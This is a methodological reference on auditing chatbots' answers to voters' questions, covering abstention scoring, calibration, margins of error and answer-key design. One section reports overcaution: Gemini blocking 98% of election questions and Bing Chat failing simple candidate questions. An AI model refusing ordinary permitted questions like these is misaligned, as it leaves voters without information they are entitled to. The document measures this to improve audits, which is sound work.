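AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave the models no search tools and told them that abstaining was better than being wrong. The main score is right answers minus wrong answers, as a percentage of all questions, so k is 1. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

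The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to confuse with the selective error rate. It divides the wrong answers by all the questions that the model didn't get right, including those it declined:

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly correct + wrong + abstained)

In the example of 100 questions, system A has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains, and system B's rate is 4/34, or 12%. Jackson and colleagues report rates of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. Leaving aside partly correct answers, their selective error rates were almost the same, at about 58% and 56%. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but its answers were no more reliable.

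Models have improved greatly since then. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports the lowest rate on a newer version of the benchmark for any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the formula is the same, the model gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions, and its selective error rate was below 5%. The questions don't cover voting, so the figure can't replace an election audit, but it shows that a model can now answer many hard questions and decline most of those it would get wrong.

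### Measuring calibration

To decline the right questions, a system needs some indication of which answers are doubtful. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated chatbot gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. An auditor can check this with a calibration curve, which groups answers by confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

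The Brier score condenses this into one number. For N answers, let pⱼ be the confidence in answer j, and let yⱼ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

Lower is better, and a system that is always certain and always right scores zero. Suppose that three chatbots each get 80 of 100 questions right:

| Confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
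| 95% on every answer | No | 0.18 |
| 80% on every answer | Yes | 0.16 |
| 90% on 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and 40% on 20 answers, of which 8 are right | Yes | 0.12 |

The second chatbot is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a voter tell a good answer from a bad one. The third chatbot's confidence does help. If it abstained on the 20 doubtful questions, its selective error rate would fall from 20% to 10%. A calibration curve alone wouldn't show this advantage, since both chatbots' points lie on the diagonal.

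These measures all need a confidence level for each answer, and consumer chatbots rarely provide one. An auditor can ask for a percentage, but most voters don't, and asking may itself change the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found limits in how well stated confidence works and carries over to new tasks.

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the question many times and take the share of runs that agree. If eight of ten runs give the same deadline, the confidence is 80%. The chatbot doesn't have to supply a confidence figure, but someone has to decide whether two long answers agree. The method also fails when every run finds the same misleading page. A chatbot that relied on Arizona's online statute for the signature deadline could give the same wrong date in all ten runs, which would count as 100% confidence. Voters also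 see only one run, so they can't tell how well it agrees with others.

Voters can see an answer's confidence only in its wording, so an auditor can have raters code each hedge. But many hedges are routine. If nearly every response ends by telling the user to check with the county, voters can't use that sentence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Raters should count only hedges attached to a particular claim, such as a warning that a deadline changed recently. Turning "usually" or "probably" into a percentage is also arbitrary, but an auditor can instead compare the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. If 12 of 30 hedged answers are wrong and only 8 of 70 unhedged ones are, the hedges give voters useful information.

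Kalai and colleagues suggest a test called behavioural calibration, which doesn't require the system to state its confidence. The auditor runs the same questions with several confidence targets in the prompt. When the target is 90%, at least 90% of the answers the system gives should be right, and it should answer fewer questions as the target rises. The test shows whether the system can adjust its caution when told to, but not how cautious it is when a voter asks an ordinary question.

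### False certainty about conditional rules

In ISD's audit, De la Fuente and colleagues found a problem with confidence as well as accuracy. They describe a pattern of "false certainty", in which models gave definite answers about rules without warning users that the rules had exceptions or had changed recently. They recommend that developers calibrate models to express uncertainty about such rules and about rules that vary between jurisdictions.

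Seven of the 12 responses to the question about the Arizona signature deadline were wrong. If all 12 had expressed complete confidence, their Brier score, on which lower is better, would have been 7/12, or 0.58. The same answers given with 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

This calculation is only an illustration, because ISD's codes don't record confidence. ISD coded 16% of English responses as "incomplete", but that code also covers ambiguous and hedging responses, so the published share can't show whether models hedged too much or too little. A developer who followed the advice to express more uncertainty might see more answers receive that code. ISD also ran each question only once, so its results can't be used to measure agreement across runs. The same model sometimes got a point right in one answer and wrong in another, which is some indirect evidence of inconsistency.

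A chatbot may be unsure how a conditional rule applies to a voter for two reasons. It may not know the rule, in which case it should say so or refer the voter elsewhere. Or it may know the rule but lack a fact about the voter, such as whether their ballot includes a federal race. The best response then says with full confidence that the deadline is five calendar days after the election if there is a federal race in 2026, and the ordinary deadline if there isn't. Adding "probably" to a single deadline would make the response less confident without making it more useful. Raters therefore need one code for doubt about the rule and another for conditions that the response states.

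### A model with two stages

The item response models described earlier in this reference have two outcomes, right and wrong. An analyst who fits one to systems that sometimes abstain has to call each abstention right or wrong, or delete it. A two-stage model avoids this by first predicting whether the system answers, and then whether the answer is right:

P(answers) = 1/(1 + exp(−(φ − c)))

P(correct, if it answers) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

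In the first line, φ (phi) is the system's readiness to answer, and c is the item's tendency to make systems abstain. The second line is the Rasch model, with ability θ and difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities from the two lines. A third line of the same form could predict whether an abstention includes a useful referral, which would cover all four outcomes.

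For example, two systems might have equal ability (θ = 1), but one answers readily (φ = 3) and the other is cautious (φ = 1). Half of the test items are easy (b = −1, c = 0) and half are hard (b = 1, c = 2).

| | Ready system | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Answers easy items | 95% | 73% |
| Answers hard items | 73% | 27% |
| Correct, out of all items | 60% | 39% |
| Wrong, out of all items | 24% | 11% |
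| Abstains | 16% | 50% |
| Selective error rate | 28% | 22% |

Both systems are wrong on 12% of the easy questions they answer and 50% of the hard ones. The cautious system has a lower selective error rate only because a larger share of the questions it answers are easy. A low selective error rate, like a high accuracy, can come from a favourable mix of questions. System B's 5.7% might mean that B is more accurate than A on the same questions, or only that B declined the questions on which A made most of its mistakes. Comparing the two on the 70 questions that both answered would show which explanation is right.

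There is evidence that the stages measure different things. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sorts a model's responses into correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to questions that have no answer. Confidence separated the correct answers from the rest, but it barely separated the other two groups from each other. A chatbot that abstained whenever its confidence was low could not reliably distinguish a question it should research further from one that nobody can answer.

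The second stage is fitted only to the questions that a system answered. If a chatbot answers a hard question only when a search finds the right page, its answers will make the question look easier than it is. An auditor can check for this by asking for a best guess on the declined questions in a separate conversation, while keeping those guesses out of the headline error rate. The two-stage model also has twice as many parameters for each question as the Rasch model, so an audit of six systems provides too little data to fit it. Such an audit can still report coverage and selective error for each type of question.

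### Questions that should and shouldn't get an answer

Giving chatbots credit for abstention can hide unhelpfulness. A chatbot that refers every question elsewhere makes no errors but is little use. When Google's Gemini app blocked 98% of election questions in 2024, its selective error rate could cover only the other 2%. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a research and advocacy organisation, found that Microsoft's Bing Chat often failed to answer simple questions about candidates, and judged that this made it a less valuable source of information. The safeguard was also inconsistent, so Bing Chat still gave wrong answers to other questions.

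An auditor can meet this objection by including both questions that a system should answer and questions that it shouldn't answer as asked. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets with both kinds, and sorted the second kind into six scenarios. Each has a counterpart among voting questions:

| Scenario | Voting question | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who will win the race for governor? | Says that the result isn't known yet |
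| False premise | How do I vote by post? (where postal voting isn't allowed) | Corrects the premise and explains how to vote |
| Stale information | When is the primary? (just after the date moved) | Checks a current source, or warns that the date may have changed |
| Subjective | Which judge should I vote for? | Describes the candidates without choosing |
| Missing context | The county rejected my ballot. Can I fix it? | Asks for the reason, or explains each case |
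| Unclear intent | When is the deadline? | Asks which deadline the voter means |

Democracy Reporting International, which supports democratic institutions, audited four chatbots by asking them ten questions about each of ten EU countries. Some questions had false premises. For example, it asked how to vote by post in countries that don't permit it, where even a fluent list of steps would be a wrong answer.

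Kirichenko and colleagues use a broader definition of abstention than the one here. Theirs includes partial answers and answers with caveats, so a correct deadline with a warning about exceptions could count as an abstention. They measure recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. A system that always abstains has perfect recall but poor precision. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses 8,220 of the benchmark's prompts, of which 3,678 are unanswerable, so such a system's precision would be 44.7%.

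*Dr. No* (2026) reports a stricter measure, dual accuracy, for models that answer questions about images. Each answerable question has an unanswerable twin, and a model gets credit only if it answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. A system that always answers or always abstains scores zero. In an election audit, the answerable question could include enough detail to identify the polling place, and its twin could omit that detail. If a chatbot answered 90% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 70% of the unanswerable ones, its dual accuracy would be 63%, assuming the two results were independent.

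An auditor can also separate caution from judgment by testing a chatbot on both questions it should answer and questions it should decline. The measure is the log odds of answering the first kind minus the log odds of answering the second. A chatbot that answers 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second has a difference of ln 9 − ln(3/7), or about 3.0. One that answers 50% and 5% has a difference of about 2.9. The second chatbot is much more cautious, but the two are almost equally good at telling the questions apart. A chatbot that declines the same share of both kinds has a difference of zero, even if it makes few errors.

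A chatbot's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it abstains when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, all now old, and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models more accurate but reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that stronger reasoning models were still not consistently better with unanswerable questions. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain and explain what was missing matched or beat much larger ones.

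The division into two kinds of question can't be permanent. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that most benchmarks label a question as unanswerable for every model, although the reason for not answering may be specific to one model. A chatbot with a live lookup tool and the voter's full address can name the polling place, while one without the tool should refer the voter to the state. When OpenAI added voting locations to ChatGPT, a referral stopped being the best available response to such a question and became unhelpful. An auditor's key should therefore record which questions each product had the means to answer on each test date.

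## How uncertain the percentages are

Whichever rule an auditor uses for errors and abstentions, the resulting percentage depends partly on chance. Other questions on the same topics would have given a different figure, and so might a second run of the same questions. Auditors can express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Half the width of the interval is the margin of error. If a share p of n independent responses are wrong, the margin is approximately

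1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the January 2024 workshop, the teams rated half of 130 responses inaccurate. The formula gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 41% to 59%.

### 130 responses to 26 questions

That margin is too narrow for a claim about voters' questions in general. The workshop used only 26 questions, and all five models can get the same hard question wrong, as they did with the one about registering in Nevada. The same team also rated all five responses to each question, so a strict team could fail all five.

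Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of responses to each question and r is the average correlation between two responses to the same question. With a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. The 130 responses carry as much information as 130/2.6 = 50 independent ones, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √2.6.

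| Correlation within a question | Equivalent independent responses | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | ±9 |
| 0.4 | 50 | ±14 |
| 1 | 26 | ±19 |

The 0.4 is an illustration, but an auditor can estimate the design effect from the results. If the five responses to each question were independent and half of all responses were wrong, the variance of the questions' error rates would be 0.25/5 = 0.05. If the auditor finds a variance of 0.13 instead, the design effect is 0.13/0.05 = 2.6. Proof News published every rating, so anyone can do this calculation for the workshop.

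For a single model, the problem is mostly the small number of questions. GPT-4 gave 5 inaccurate responses out of 26. The simple formula for a confidence interval works poorly with so few errors. A common alternative, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of 8.5% to 38%. That range assumes the questions are unrelated. Proof News treated them as independent but acknowledged a fair amount of overlap. Seven of them asked where to vote in a particular zip code, and the teams accepted GPT-4's answers to all seven. If those seven count as one question, GPT-4 failed 5 out of 20, and the range becomes 11% to 47%.

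GPT-4 led the other models by a wide margin, but Claude was only about four questions ahead of Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Proof News said it was unclear whether the differences among those four would hold up in a more robust sample.

### Which questions the claim is about

The wider margin is too wide if the claim is only that these five models got half of these 26 questions wrong, because the questions are then fixed and their difficulty is part of what the audit describes. The remaining uncertainty comes from the models, which might answer differently on another run, and from the raters. With a correlation of 0.4, variation between questions makes up 40% of the total variance. Removing it leaves a margin of at most 8.6 × √0.6, or about 7 points, which is smaller than the 9 points from the simple formula.

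Using the 26 questions to judge how these models answer voters' questions in general means treating them as a sample from a much larger set, so the 14-point margin of error applies. The questions must also be representative of that larger set, because the margin of error doesn't account for a poor choice of questions.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes benchmark accuracy on a fixed set of questions from generalised accuracy across all the similar questions an evaluator could have asked. The paper recommends explicit statistical models, in particular generalized linear mixed models, which include the hierarchical logistic model for sparse audits. These models can estimate how hard each question is and how much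 of the variation comes from each source.

NIST's guidance responds to evaluations that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or don't adequately quantify uncertainty, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. Election auditors don't yet have a settled standard to follow. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge, and it invited comments on a separate draft until the end of March 2026.

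### What zero errors can show

States United found no factual errors in 402 responses. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong because a system with a small error rate can easily produce 402 responses without a mistake.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. For 402 responses, the true rate could be as high as 3/402, or about 0.75%. At most 323 of the responses contained prose, and the limit for those alone is 0.93%.

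These limits also assume that the responses are independent, but States United repeated a short list of questions. It asked eight questions about each of three states, plus who was running for up to three offices in each, and one question about swing states. That makes at most 34 different questions, or about 12 responses to each. If responses to the same question have a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is about 5.3 and the 402 responses give about as much information as 75 independent ones, so the limit rises to roughly 4%. If every repeat of a question gave the same result, the limit would be about 9%.

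So 0.75% is a reasonable upper limit on the error rate for these two products on this list of questions, in the weeks of the test. The same result would be compatible with a true error rate of several per cent on basic voting questions in general.

Repeated questions also weaken the evidence that ChatGPT improved. If its error rate had stayed the same, the chance of an error-free second round would have been one in a million, assuming the responses were independent. But they covered at most 34 different questions. If responses to the same question always agreed, the chance would have been about 5%, which is low but not low enough to rule out luck.

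### More questions or more runs

An auditor who can score twice as many responses could double the number of questions or run each question twice. To choose between them, the auditor can use generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s. This involves estimating how much of the variance in test results comes from each source, then calculating how precise the average would be under different designs.

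In an election audit, uncertainty comes from the systems, questions, runs, scorers and dates, and from interactions among them. Systems and questions interact when a question is hard for one chatbot and easy for another.

As an invented example, take a group of chatbots that answer 70% of questions correctly on average. A single right-or-wrong result then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which might divide like this:

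| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Systems | 0.02 |
| Questions | 0.06 |
| Interaction of systems and questions | 0.05 |
| Runs of the same question on the same system | 0.08 |

For one chatbot's accuracy over all such questions, the error variance is

(0.06 + 0.05)/number of questions + 0.08/(number of questions × runs per question)

The variance between systems is left out because the auditor wants to know about this particular chatbot. More questions shrink both terms, but more runs shrink only the second. If the claim concerns only the questions in the test, the first term disappears.

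| Questions | Runs of each | Responses to score | Margin for all such questions | Margin for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 150 | ±7.0 | ±4.5 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | ±6.2 | ±3.2 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±4.9 | ±3.2 |
| 150 | 20 | 3,000 | ±5.4 | ±1.0 |

Asking 300 questions once gives a more precise estimate of a chatbot's general accuracy than asking 150 questions 20 times, and it takes a tenth of the scoring work. Repeated runs are useful when the questions are fixed, such as when a monitor wants to know whether a chatbot's answers to a particular set of prompts changed this week. Metaxa and Engler wanted 15 to 25 runs of each prompt for this purpose.

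ISD ran each prompt once, so its first row of results would look like the first row of this table. A single run was a sensible way to estimate overall accuracy on a limited budget, but it leaves the interaction and the run variance mixed together. If DeepSeek failed a question that Gemini answered correctly, nobody can tell whether DeepSeek usually fails that question or failed it by chance in that run. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat differences between models or states as "indicative rather than exact". Repeating even a few dozen of the questions would have let them estimate the run variance.

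Differences between scorers and between dates add errors that asking more questions can't remove. Suppose some scorers are stricter than others, so that one scorer's error rates are typically 3 points higher or lower than another's for the same answers. If one person scores all 150 responses in the first row of the table, the margin rises from 7.0 to 9.1 points. Dividing the responses evenly among seven scorers reduces it to 7.3. Similarly, a single-day audit is fully exposed to that day's conditions, such as a temporary fault in a chatbot's search tool, however many questions it includes.

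### IFPG's 151,872 answers

IFPG collected far more answers than the other three US audits of 2026. Its contractor, Dewey Digital, put questions about 63 close races to seven AI products and gathered 151,872 answers between 24 July and 20 October. That is about 255 answers a day from each product, or four per race, so most of the answers probably came from repeating a few hundred questions.

One case from the study shows the effect of repetition. In October, the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had fabricated survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of the collected answers quoted the firm's polls. These answers appeared on 83 of the 85 days, but in only 15 of the 63 races. They show how far one fabricated source can spread, but not how often chatbots repeat fake polls in general, because there was only one fake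 pollster. Collecting for another 85 days would have added hundreds of answers about the same firm.

Voting rules create similar clusters. In one of IFPG's examples, the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan congressional district were later than the real ones. Michigan sets those deadlines for the whole state, so a chatbot that gets them wrong may repeat the error for every Michigan race in the study.

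The 13.9% error rate for IFPG's voting-logistics questions comes from a sample of answers collected in October. In the same sample, 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Gardner doesn't give the sample size when announcing the results, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for either figure.

About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot also produced three-quarters of the clear errors across all topics. Gardner concludes that the choice of chatbot matters more than the choice of question.

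Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of about 23 points between Claude and ChatGPT unless the October sample was very small or contained very few different questions. Even with only 40 independent answers from each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 points.

If all seven products supplied equal shares of the sample, an overall error rate of 13.9% means that the other four averaged about 7%. The variance between the seven error rates is then about 0.010, out of a total of 0.139 × 0.861 = 0.120 for a single answer, so differences between products would explain roughly 8% of the variation in whether an answer is wrong. The same calculation for ISD's English test gives about 6%. The rest of the variation comes from questions, interactions, runs, scorers and dates.

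Differences between questions would explain as much of the variation in error rates as differences between platforms if, for example, a fifth of the questions had an average error rate of 34% and the rest 9%. Such a gap is quite possible, because in ISD's test 15% of all answers were outdated or inaccurate, but on four questions the rate was between 58% and 75%. To show that the platform matters more, IFPG would need to report how much error rates varied between questions, after allowing for chance.

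Other results in the same study depended heavily on the question. When questions repeated attacks on candidates, the share of citations going to sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% to 4%. Gardner attributes that shift to what the user asks rather than which platform answers. Voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

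Whether a chatbot quoted the fake polls depended on both the question and the product. Only 15 races had any Wedgewood numbers to repeat, but the product also had a large effect, since Copilot quoted them in 298 answers and Gemini in 13. The difference between products may still be more useful to voters, because they can choose which chatbot to use but can't swap a question about their registration deadline for an easier one.

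A large sample also can't show whether IFPG tested the right version of each product. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR story in which Anthropic objected that some of the research used a developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG told NPR that it had checked Claude's answers from both the interface and the website and found them comparable. If they weren't, collecting more answers through the interface wouldn't remove the resulting bias from Claude's error rate.

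### Comparing two chatbots on the same questions

Auditors can compare chatbots more precisely than they can measure each one if all the chatbots answer the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every score but has less effect on the differences between scores. In the invented decomposition above, the 0.06 for questions cancels out when an auditor subtracts one chatbot's score from another's.

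The general formula for the variance of a difference is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If the two chatbots' results have equal variances and a correlation of r, asking both the same questions rather than different ones multiplies the variance of the difference between their scores by 1 − r. With a correlation of 0.4, it takes 40% fewer questions to reach the same precision.

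In ISD's English test, GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers to 134 of 150 questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 126, a difference of 5.3 points. An analyst who treated the two scores as unrelated would calculate a margin of 7.7 points and conclude that the models might be equally good. But the questions that both got right, or both got wrong, don't help to tell the models apart. The evidence is in the questions on which only one succeeded. If GPT-5.5 alone was right on x questions and Gemini alone was right on y, the margin for n questions is

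1.96 × √(x + y − (x − y)²/n) / n

The scores fix x − y at 8, but they don't fix x or y:

| Only GPT-5.5 right | Only Gemini right | Difference and margin |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 13 | 5.3 ± 7.6 |
| 14 | 6 | 5.3 ± 5.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 5.3 ± 3.6 |

In the first row, the two models' results are almost unrelated, so comparing them question by question adds very little. In the last row, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every question Gemini did and eight more, which is fairly strong evidence that it was better on questions like these. ISD's published percentages fit all three rows. De la Fuente and colleagues offer the full dataset to researchers on request, so one could check which row is closest to the truth.

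Clustering still affects paired comparisons, because seven of ISD's 15 questions for each state were standard ones repeated in all ten states. A model that handles one of them badly may lose points ten times. An analyst can allow for this by averaging the differences within each standard question before calculating the margin of error. Six models also make 15 possible pairs. If all six were equally good, each pair would still have a 5% chance of showing a difference outside its margin, so an analyst who checked every pair would find 0.75 false differences on average.

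## Building a question set that keeps the causes apart

Asking more questions makes an error rate more precise but doesn't explain it. In ISD's test, three of the four questions with the most errors involved a rule that was both complicated and recently changed. A thousand more questions like these wouldn't show whether the complexity or the change caused the errors, so an auditor has to separate the two when choosing the questions.

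### From a claim to a list of voters' questions

The auditor first writes down the claim that the results should support. For the 2026 midterms, it could have been: "In the first week of October, the free version of this chatbot gave wrong answers to X% of the questions that English-speaking voters in ten named states had about how to vote." To support this claim, the auditor must test the app instead of the developer interface, make sure that every answer key is correct for that week, and draw the questions from a list of what voters ask, called a sampling frame.

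No complete list of voters' questions exists, so the auditor has to combine partial ones. Official FAQs can show which subjects a test has missed, but not how often voters ask about them. An auditor should also check a borrowed list before drawing from it. For example, the collection by Rawte and colleagues has no official question-and-answer pairs for Illinois, and its published statistics for Maryland and Minnesota are identical in every column to the third decimal place, which suggests that one state's data overwrote the other's.

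Call logs are a better guide to how often voters ask about each subject. Democracy NC's *6,000 Calls and Counting* (2026) describes 6,460 calls to a North Carolina voter hotline between August and November 2024. About 47% concerned voting in person, 26% registration and 14% voting by mail. Another 390 calls (6%) reported problems with voter ID. Many voters were voting under the state's photo ID rule for the first time in 2024, so this figure gives a rough idea of how often people need help with a changed rule.

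These proportions don't carry over directly to chatbots. Calls tended to be most numerous in counties where the hotline's partner groups were most active. Nearly half of the calls came in November, mostly in the five days up to the election, and someone calling from a polling place has different problems from someone planning a vote at home. Election offices' own logs are patchy. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voter Hotline Study* reported that only about 5% of US election offices had a dedicated hotline, though its survey dates from 2007. The national Election Protection hotline is a larger source, and *Calling for the Vote* analyses its nearly 200,000 reports from 2020.

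Written messages may come closest to what people type into a chatbot. According to Democracy Works' *Help Desk Heroes* (2024), the organisation's staff answered 49,659 texts and emails from users of its TurboVote service that year. Many users didn't realise a person would reply. Users asked about registering after a move, ID, and whether officials had counted their absentee ballots. Many students asked whether to vote at their home or college address. But these users had already signed up for voting reminders, so they may be better prepared than most voters.

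Search data mainly help with wording the questions. FOX 10 Phoenix's *2022 Elections* (2022) lists searches that were rising in Arizona just before that year's vote, such as "Where can I vote tomorrow" and "Did my friend vote". A rising search isn't necessarily a common one, so the list doesn't show how often people ask each question. *Searching for Representation* (2021) found that people looking for their member of Congress often gave no location, or only their state. A test that names the county in every question would therefore be unrealistically easy.

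Even a carefully assembled list of questions can have gaps. For *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024), an audit of election searches, researchers found that their list had too few general questions about candidates and too few partisan ones, so they added queries written by eligible voters. Three people then independently sorted the queries into categories. An election auditor should also have queries sorted this way before testing any chatbot.

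### Eight cells of 30 items

The auditor next labels every question by topic, state and complexity. People are poor at guessing what language models find hard, so complexity should depend on something the auditor can count. A question has low complexity if one rule without exceptions answers it, and high complexity if the answer depends on further conditions.

The last two labels are "changed" and "answerable". A rule counts as changed if it has changed since the last election of the same kind (November 2022 for the 2026 midterms). A question is answerable if it contains every fact about the voter that the answer depends on.

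These Arizona questions vary in complexity, in whether the rule has changed, and in whether they include enough information to answer. "When is the 2026 primary?" is simple, answerable and about a changed rule. "How long do I have to fix a mismatched signature after the November 2026 election?" is also answerable and about a changed rule, but it is complex. If the voter doesn't say which election, that question can't be answered as asked. If the voter asks the same thing about a city election with no federal race, the rule hasn't changed. "Where do I vote?" is simple and about an unchanged rule, but nobody can answer it without the voter's address.

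Crossing the three factors gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The auditor draws 30 items at random from the questions in each cell, and phrases each item in two ways, once as an official FAQ would and once as a voter might type it. With three runs of each phrasing, the count for one system is

8 × 30 × 2 × 3 = 1,440 responses

Both phrasings must ask for the same information, so one answer key works for both. ISD's direct question about the four digits on Utah's mail ballots and its broader questions about voting by mail would be separate items, because a good answer to one can leave out details that belong in a good answer to the other.

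If scoring a response against a finished key takes three minutes, scoring one system takes 72 hours. Having a second person also score a fifth of the responses raises the total to about 86 hours. Six systems would then take about 518 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work for one person. For comparison with the assumed three minutes, Democracy Works staff dealt with 8,149 messages in 300 hours on Election Day and the day before, or about 2.2 minutes each, but they were writing answers, not checking every claim and link in someone else's.

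An auditor can halve the work by running every phrasing once and repeating only a quarter of the items. This reduces the work to 720 responses and 36 hours per system, and the repeated items still show how much answers vary between runs.

Every item contributes to all three comparisons. To measure the effect of changed rules, the auditor compares 120 items about changed rules with 120 about unchanged ones, and both groups have the same mix of complexity and answerability. The auditor then divides the same 240 items by complexity to measure its effect.

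### What goes into an answer key

The key for the Arizona signature question could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference answer | Sunday 8 November 2026, five calendar days after the election |
| Official source | House Bill 2785 of 2024, with a note that the permanent statute still gives five business days |
| Dates of validity | From the passage of the 2024 law to 8 November 2026 |
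| Essential elements | The deadline, as a date or as five calendar days |
| Optional elements | How to contact the county; how to check a ballot's status |
| Errors that could cost a vote | Any later deadline; saying that the voter need not respond |
| Errors that could cost time | The wrong office to contact |
| Second check | Name of the election official, and the date |

Answer keys need dates because a correct answer can become outdated. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five popular sets of factual questions released between 2017 and 2023. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date. One answer still listed China as the world's most populous country. On one of the five sets, GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong on 24% of the time-sensitive questions because it gave the current answer. These figures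 are approximate because a search program supplied the current answers, and reviewers who checked a sample of them found that about a tenth didn't match the pages the program had retrieved.

An answer key that separates essential from optional elements defines in advance what counts as an incomplete answer. De la Fuente and colleagues list only essential elements in their keys. With both lists, a short answer can pass if it contains what the voter needs to act.

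The severity of an error can depend on the voter's situation. A deadline that is too early may only make some voters hurry, but a voter who hears about the mismatch on Saturday, and whose chatbot says the deadline was Friday, may give up with a day left. The auditor should think through such cases while writing the key, before seeing which chatbot made which mistake.

Scorers can then use a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response. In their benchmark on party positions, Peters and colleagues had AI judges answer only questions of this kind, and applied the scoring rules afterwards. For the Arizona item, the scorer would record whether the response gives a deadline, whether that deadline is correct, and whether it gives any others. The auditor could later apply a stricter rule to the recorded answers without anyone rereading the responses.

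An election official should answer each question independently before seeing the key. A researcher who looked up the signature deadline on the Arizona Legislature's website would find the statute and record the wrong date with an official citation. Someone who processes ballots in 2026 is much more likely to know about the temporary rule. If researching and checking each answer takes an hour, the full set takes 240 hours, but the same key can be used for every chatbot.

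### Testing the questions before the audit

A pilot can reveal faults in the items that their writers missed. The most useful warning sign is an item that better systems fail more often than weaker ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) finds such items by correlating models' success on one item with their scores on all the others. For one question in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, the correlation was 0.84. For two others it was near zero or negative, because some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these questions.

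Auditors don't need a fitted item response model for this check. Land and Bikel also ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key. Of the 200 items ranked most suspicious, 91.5% had a wrong key, compared with 95% for their full method. The figure fell to 73.5% when they counted disagreement among all the models equally, so the check works better when it counts only the strongest models.

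A person still has to check each flagged question to find out what is wrong with it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports that experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of flagged questions, depending on the benchmark. Some faults are in the grading rather than the answer key. About 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had faults, and over 90% of those were grading faults. In one case, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". A grader for election questions could make the same mistake by rejecting "the Sunday after the election" because the key says 8 November.

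Such faults can badly distort a ranking. Researchers found that about 5% of the questions in an earlier revision of GSM8K were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before the correction and the second-highest after it.

The same paper recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten developers to find faulty items. With only six systems, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.8 or below −0.8 to be distinguishable from chance. An auditor who can't run dozens of cheaper models with web search should instead reread every item that either of the two best systems failed. If each failed 12% of the 240 items, that would be at most 58 items.

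These statistics are also meant to detect items that are faulty across all systems and conditions. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) explicitly leaves out items that go wrong only for particular groups. An election audit in two languages therefore needs a separate check of each translation.

Questions that every chatbot answers correctly should stay in the test if they were drawn at random. Removing them after the pilot would raise the measured error rate even though the chatbots had not changed.

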